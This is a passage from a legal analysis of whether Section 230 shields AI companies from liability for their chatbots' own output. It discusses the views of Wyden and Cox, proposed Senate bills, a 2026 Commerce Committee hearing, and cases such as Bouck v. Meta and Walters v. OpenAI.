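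Wyden and Cox's position is compatible with much of this, since Cox has said that the first question is whether the AI is creating content. Andre Hiroki reported that Miers later warned, in a panel discussion, that a blanket rule against protecting AI could reach the ranking, sorting and editing of other people's posts. That is a fair objection to a rule that covers all uses of AI, but not to one that covers only the creation of content. It does count against Wyden and Cox's statement that applications such as ChatGPT create content "by definition", because a court has to determine whether an application created a particular sentence.

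### Four answers about one dentist

Suppose a dentist sues an AI company over a false statement its chatbot wrote about him. Whether Section 230 protects the company depends largely on where the statement came from.

Suppose a user asks for reviews of Hale, and the chatbot finds a former patient's post and quotes it exactly: "He billed me for a crown I never got." The patient made this up. The patient is the provider of that sentence, and the company contributed nothing to it. Although the chatbot generates other text, it did not generate this sentence, so Section 230 should protect the company even under Cox's strict wording. The protection would not extend to a sentence the chatbot wrote to introduce the quotation, such as "Hale has a history of insurance fraud". It might also fail if the chatbot cut the quotation in a way that changed its meaning, as in the seizure example.

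A chatbot's summary can merge two people with the same name. One web page correctly describes Hale's dental practice, and another correctly reports that a different Martin Hale went to prison for fraud. The chatbot writes that the Ohio dentist went to prison for fraud. The defamatory part is the connection between the two men, which neither page makes, though Miers could say that every fact came from a third party. The software has written the equivalent of the misleading ellipsis that was already in the source in *O'Kroley*. The summary is unprotected under Wyden and Cox's rule, and it should also be unprotected under the material contribution test, because the merger is what makes the sentence libelous.

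A July 2026 post in Techdirt's *Liability stories* describes a similar case in Germany. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, linked two Munich publishers to scams after mixing them up with other companies. A Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google and treated the overview as Google's own content. The court applied German law, so its ruling is no guide to Section 230, but the judges had to answer much the same factual question of who had linked the publishers to scams.

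**An invented crime.** A user asks who Hale is, and the chatbot replies that he pleaded guilty to assaulting a patient. No page contains this claim, and the user did not suggest it. This example supports Wyden and Cox most clearly, because the law protects information provided by another and nobody else provided the accusation. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, argued on The Volokh Conspiracy that Congress chose to protect intermediaries that carry other people's messages, not companies whose products compose messages nobody else has expressed. The company's best remaining argument is that it is not "responsible" for an error it never wanted. That may help it defend against the libel claim, where fault matters, but it is a weak reason for calling the accusation someone else's.

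A user types a false claim into a chatbot, "hale steals pills from his office, make this sound professional". The chatbot returns, "Dr. Hale has repeatedly taken medication from his practice for personal use," and the user posts it as a review.

In this case, Cox's wording and the material contribution test may lead to different results. The chatbot helped to create the sentence, so the company has no immunity under Cox's wording. Under the material contribution test, correcting the grammar and tone of a libel does not make the company responsible for it, because the accusation of theft came from the user. *Accusearch* supports the same conclusion, unless the company's product specifically encourages false accusations.

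But besides correcting the grammar, the chatbot added "repeatedly" and "for personal use", which the user never said and which make the accusation worse. A court could find the user and the company each responsible for part of the sentence, as with the newspaper editor who rewrites a reader's comment. Courts have begun to face this question in advertising. In *Bouck v. Meta*, Meta's AI tools had allegedly contributed to the wording of advertisements, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog. If the chatbot had only fixed the spelling, I think the company should keep its protection, and Cox's sentence would need the qualification that the contribution must be to what makes the content unlawful.

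## How have Congress, commentators and courts treated their view?

If Wyden and Cox are right, Congress does not have to amend Section 230 to let people sue over what ChatGPT writes. Some members have tried to amend it anyway, partly because they do not trust the courts to agree with Wyden and Cox. Judges have had few chances to decide the question, since the best-known lawsuits over chatbots have centered on other issues.

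### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

On 14 June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* (S. 1993). The bill would stop Section 230 from blocking any civil claim or criminal charge against an online service if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence". In such cases, services would keep only the protection for removing objectionable material in good faith. The bill defines generative AI as a system that can produce "novel" text, images or other media from prompts or other data that a person supplies.

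The sponsors were inconsistent about whether their bill would change the law. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), the announcement from Senator Hawley's office, they wrote that the bill would "clarify" that the immunity does not apply, but also that it "strips immunity from AI companies". Since a bill can only strip an immunity that exists, Reason's *A.I. Needs Section 230 To Flourish*, published the same month, argued that the two senators must agree with Jess Miers that Section 230 already shielded chatbots.

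That is a weak inference, because legislators often write laws to remove doubt, and two senators' beliefs in 2023 could not change what Congress enacted in 1996. By contrast, Jeff Kosseff, a law professor who wrote a history of Section 230, cited Wyden and Cox's position in Gizmodo's *Senators Introduce Bill to Exempt AI from Section 230 Protections* and said nobody knew whether the bill "would even be necessary".

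The bill also went well beyond Wyden and Cox's reading, because it made immunity depend on whether generative AI was involved rather than on who created the content. Suppose a social network uses a language model to screen posts, and the model misses a user's libel. Wyden and Cox would protect the network because the user wrote the post. Under the bill, the victim could argue that the network had no immunity because its conduct involved the use of generative AI.

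Ten organizations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, made a similar objection in a letter to the Senate's leaders on 11 December 2023 (R Street Institute, 2023). The signatories cited Wyden and Cox as one side of an unresolved debate among supporters of Section 230, and Miers as the other. They took neither side, but complained that the bill's overbroad wording would cut the debate short. They thought its definition of generative AI could cover autocomplete and perhaps spellcheckers. They also pointed out that the bill would apply even if the AI had not contributed to what made the content unlawful.

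One of their examples was a musician who writes libelous lyrics and has an AI tool sing them. Under the bill, the tool's provider would lose its immunity even though the musician supplied the whole libel. The material contribution test would probably protect the provider, but Cox's stricter wording might not, because the tool helped create the recording. The example is therefore a problem for Cox as well as for the bill.

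The signatories also worried about state law, because the bill would have lifted Section 230's bar on conflicting state laws wherever generative AI was involved. They cited a 2023 Texas proposal to criminalize providing information on how to obtain abortion drugs. If Texas had enacted it, they argued, the state could have used it against any site that offered its users AI tools.

They exaggerated when they predicted that almost any website would become liable for virtually everything on it. A service without immunity is liable only if the plaintiff proves a claim, and under the bill the conduct behind that claim would have to involve AI. But they were right that the bill's wording covered far more than chatbots' own statements.

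Two days after the letter, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz of Texas objected. He complained that no committee had debated the bill or heard testimony on it, according to extracts in Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill*. He also feared that "simply unleashing trial lawyers" on AI companies would harm American technology in its competition with China. The Washington Examiner's *Hawley’s attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023) reported that Cruz still agreed that Section 230 was too broad.

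Cruz did not argue in those extracts that Section 230 covers chatbots, but his fear of trial lawyers rests on the assumption that the bill would expose AI companies to suits they could otherwise avoid. On Wyden and Cox's reading, that is mostly untrue. The Senate's failure to pass the bill is poor evidence about whether their reading is correct, because a senator could agree with them and still dislike the bill.

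Neither Wyden nor Cox appears to have taken a public position on S. 1993. Their Fortune article, published three months after the bill was introduced, does not name it. They criticized other proposals to amend Section 230 there because these would "put the government in charge" of what platforms publish, but those bills were about content moderation. Wyden's silence on the day Cruz objected is little evidence of his position, since one objection was enough to block the bill.

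### Would a clarifying law help?

Two weeks after Cruz's objection, the Congressional Research Service published a short paper on the question, *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its introduction mentions the comments by Section 230's "primary authors", alongside the Supreme Court argument, as a sign of interest in the subject. Its analysis relies on court decisions and scholars, and gives Wyden and Cox's opinion no separate weight. The paper concludes that results will probably vary with the product, the claim and the part of the output that the plaintiff says is illegal. This is more cautious than Wyden's view that the question is not close.

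On 18 March 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on Section 230's thirtieth anniversary. Three of the four witnesses addressed AI output, and none argued that the law protects it. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute said that AI companies' own output does not fall under a provision about third-party content (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*, Tech Policy Press). Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer now at Stanford, referred in passing to AI output as unprotected, "as some people have said", although she otherwise defended Section 230. Nobody at the hearing mentioned Wyden or Cox.

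Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, went furthest. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026), he argued that a company chooses a model's training data, fine-tunes it and sets the terms on which it runs, and so is largely responsible for creating the model's output. He thought the statute's text "seems plain" but still wanted Congress to clarify it, because courts had stretched Section 230 before. His example was *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), in which a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected online services even after someone had notified them of a libel, although a bookseller could have been liable in the same situation.

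*Zeran* is a fair warning about how far judges can extend a broad immunity. It is less useful for predicting how courts will treat chatbots, because the America Online messages came from an anonymous user and nobody doubted that they were third-party content.

Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, speaking about the design of social media, was wary of writing a new statute if the existing one already gave the right answer, because he did not want to concede that it gave the wrong one. Clarifying the law for AI carries the same risk. If Congress excluded generative AI from Section 230 starting in 2027, for example, a company sued over something its chatbot wrote in 2026 could argue that the old law must have covered generative AI. Congress could reduce this risk by stating that the new wording confirms what the law already meant. Wyden told KLCC a month before the hearing that he would like the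 law's coverage of AI tools clarified, but he has not explained how he would word the change.

Carson told the committee that a bill from Hawley and Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, would make clear that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI, but he did not name the bill. Six months earlier, Hawley and Durbin had announced the AI LEAD Act in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office. The act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design or failure to warn. Durbin and Hawley's official summary, in *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, does not mention Section 230. Design claims under a product liability law might still avoid the immunity, as the claim in *Lemmon v. Snap* did, but it is unclear from the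 summary whether someone defamed by a chatbot's words could sue.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a much broader draft the same week as the hearing. According to Roll Call (2026), the draft would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm, and would end Section 230's liability protections two years after enactment. Ending them would settle whether the law covers AI, but would also remove the protection for users' posts that Wyden and Cox wrote it to provide. Cruz, who chaired the hearing and had once called for full repeal, said he now feared that repeal would lead platforms to censor more.

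### How commentators use the statements

Writers who oppose immunity for AI often cite Wyden and Cox as if their agreement settled the matter. Those who favor it have to explain why the two are wrong about their own law. A columnist at the legal news site Above the Law called their view wrong on both law and policy, partly because of the problem with search summaries that Masnick raised.

Reason published a more careful piece in January 2026. The writer quotes Cox's 2023 statement and then asks whether a developer is responsible for content merely because its system created it. Google trains its Gemini chatbot and sets limits on it, but cannot predict every answer. The writer suggests that the chatbot itself may be the "information content provider". Volokh has pointed out that granting immunity for libelous AI output would leave the victim with nobody to sue. The statute also makes the suggestion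 harder to defend, because an information content provider must be a "person or entity", and a chatbot is not obviously either.

In 2023 Miers wrote the leading argument for protecting ChatGPT under Section 230. By 2026, as a law professor at the University of Akron, Miers told Reason in the same article that chatbots do not merely remix third-party content, and that their developers are "at least partial 'creators'" of the output and so fall outside Section 230. Miers now shares Wyden and Cox's conclusion, and agreement from a former opponent is better evidence for their reading than another quotation from either of them.

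Miers still disagrees with Wyden and Cox about what should follow. She thinks it is hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately gets around its reasonable safeguards, and she expects Congress will eventually need to write a new immunity for AI. Reason's writer opposed the Hawley-Blumenthal bill on similar grounds and preferred to let courts work out the details case by case.

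Speakers at the Cato Institute's anniversary conference in February 2026 were divided in the same way. Panelists warned that excluding generative AI from Section 230 could reshape online speech, according to Medill on the Hill, a student news service at Northwestern University. Miers objected to a blanket exclusion but also said that training a chatbot involves "a lot of human, intentional decisions". That remark supports the last step of Wyden and Cox's argument, that if a system creates content, the company behind it is responsible for that content. In his own session, Wyden described Section 230 as a set of simple principles that would carry over to the next generation of technologies.

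NetChoice, the trade group whose lawyer disagreed with Cox in 2023, marked the law's anniversary with *30 Years of 230*, a collection of eleven quotations from Wyden and Cox. None are about AI, although two come from the FIRE interview in which Cox discussed ChatGPT. A reader could still infer the two men's view of chatbots by combining Cox's 2020 point about partial complicity with Wyden's principle from New America, both of which are in the collection. NetChoice presented the quotations as a warning against repealing the law, which may be why it left AI out.

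### What weight can a court give the authors?

In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to consider legislators' later explanation of a law. The parents of a girl who had suffered seizures after a vaccination sued the vaccine's maker, relying partly on a 1987 House committee report written the year after Congress passed the vaccine-injury law in the case. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that post-enactment legislative history "is not a legitimate tool of statutory interpretation" because it could not have affected the vote.

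Wyden and Cox's statements are weaker evidence than that report, which a committee of Congress wrote a year after the vote. Wyden and Cox spoke as individuals when they gave a newspaper their views on ChatGPT, 27 years after the vote on Section 230. A judge who follows *Bruesewitz* should not treat those views as proof of what Congress meant in 1996.

Their argument can still persuade a judge. Courts regularly adopt reasoning from briefs and law review articles by people who had nothing to do with a statute. But a judge would then weigh the argument on its merits, as with those of Miers, Perault or any company's lawyer. The fact that Wyden and Cox wrote Section 230 would not be a reason to accept their claim that ChatGPT creates content "by definition."

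No ruling so far appears to cite either man on AI. The closest decision relied on earlier cases to reach a result they would endorse.

### *Bouck* and *Suddeth*

The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* said they lost money to fraudsters who advertised on Facebook and Instagram, talked up a Chinese penny stock and then sold their own shares. They alleged that the fraudsters used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates new text and images to promote an advertiser's message. Meta asked the court to dismiss the case under Section 230.

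On 24 March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, refused. He gave the example of an advertiser who asks Meta's tool for an ad promising astronomical weekly returns. The tool might add lines the advertiser never wrote, such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" In a passage quoted on Eric Goldman's blog, Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced such language without the scammers' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta".

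Here a court applied the third step of Wyden and Cox's argument. Its reasoning also answers the point about prompts that Cox avoided in his FIRE interview, since the user prompted the words but did not write them. Goldman's blog suggests reading the decision to mean that Section 230 does not cover new material a model produces, though it may cover text the model copies exactly from a user or a source.

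The ruling does not show whether Cox's strict wording is correct. The plaintiffs alleged that the AI wrote some of the false statements that deceived them, so Meta would have lost under the material contribution test too.

Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, criticized the decision. They argued that Advantage+ Creative works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers, which made a tool neutral in earlier cases. But the tools in those cases passed on or arranged users' words, while Advantage+ Creative allegedly wrote the fraudulent ones. The lawyers also thought Seeborg could have found that Meta contributed materially to the ads without calling it their creator, a label that might expose platforms to direct claims for false advertising. This objection is more serious, but it concerns liability for the ads more than immunity, because a company that helps create or develop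 content loses Section 230 protection for it.

Seeborg decided *Suddeth v. Meta* on the same day. It involved a similar fraud, in which ads falsely showed the plaintiffs endorsing investments. These plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads, but did not allege that its AI had helped write them. Seeborg dismissed the case under Section 230 because the scammers alone had chosen the false content and Meta's tools for distributing it were neutral. Wyden and Cox had made the same distinction between YouTube's recommendations, which they defended in *Gonzalez*, and ChatGPT's answers.

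The *Bouck* plaintiffs' victory lasted less than three months. On 11 June Seeborg dismissed their case because a 1998 federal law bars certain suits that bring securities fraud claims under state law. To overcome Section 230, the plaintiffs had argued that Meta helped create false statements that led them to buy shares, and that argument helped make theirs a securities fraud case. In July another judge in the same district dismissed two similar suits against Meta for the same reason.

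Seeborg's March reasoning still stands, but its authority is limited. Baran and colleagues point out that his ruling does not bind other courts and that he had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true; no one ever proved what Advantage+ Creative had written.

### Lawsuits decided on other grounds

Several plaintiffs have sued over a chatbot's own statements, which would test Wyden and Cox's view more directly than advertising does. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI in June 2023 after ChatGPT gave a journalist false information that someone had accused Walters of embezzlement. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft because an AI summary in its Bing search engine confused him with a man with a similar name who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. His case closely resembles the example of the two men named Martin Hale.

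The Congressional Research Service reported that neither defendant had raised Section 230 by the end of 2023. A federal judge sent Battle's case to arbitration in October 2024, so it produced no public ruling on Section 230. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in Walters's case under ordinary libel law. The judge found that the journalist had not believed the claim and that Walters had shown neither fault by OpenAI nor any damage. Cox told Marketplace that developers without immunity would face existing law, which in this case protected OpenAI.

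The activist Robby Starbuck has got further with his suit against Google. He alleges that its Bard chatbot, the predecessor of Gemini, falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other things. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, refused to dismiss the suit. Claims Journal reported that she relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later. Its account does not mention Section 230, so the ruling should not count as a decision that the law does not protect chatbots.

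Character.AI, a company that lets users talk to invented characters, did not raise Section 230 as a defense against the family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who killed himself in 2024. Nolan (2025), in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*, quotes Pete Furlong, who worked on the family's side. Furlong took this as a sign that companies know the defense probably would not work. He may be right, but he was not neutral, and a company may have a tactical reason to keep a weak argument out of court, since every later plaintiff could cite a decision rejecting it.

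Grok could produce a harder case, because Musk's companies both generate the images and run the network on which people share them. At the March hearing, Senator Luján asked Carson about Musk using Grok to put someone's face on a naked body. Carson, who had just said that generative AI should not be under Section 230 at all, answered that Musk "probably has some 230 immunity for that", although Carson would not grant it. Wyden and Cox's reading would give Musk's companies no immunity for making such an image, though X may be immune for hosting one that a user made with another company's software. In January 2026 Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI, alleging that Grok had produced sexualized images of her. A court that reached Section 230 in her case would have to separate generating the images from hosting them.

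Appeals courts may now take longer to resolve whether Section 230 covers generative AI. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta*, a social media case, that a company cannot immediately appeal a decision denying it Section 230 immunity. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objected that this would make it harder for services to have suits over users' speech dismissed early. The ruling also affects AI companies in the western states, where many are based. A company that loses on Section 230, as Meta did in *Bouck*, will usually have to wait until the case ends to appeal. If it wins the case for some other reason, it will have nothing to appeal.
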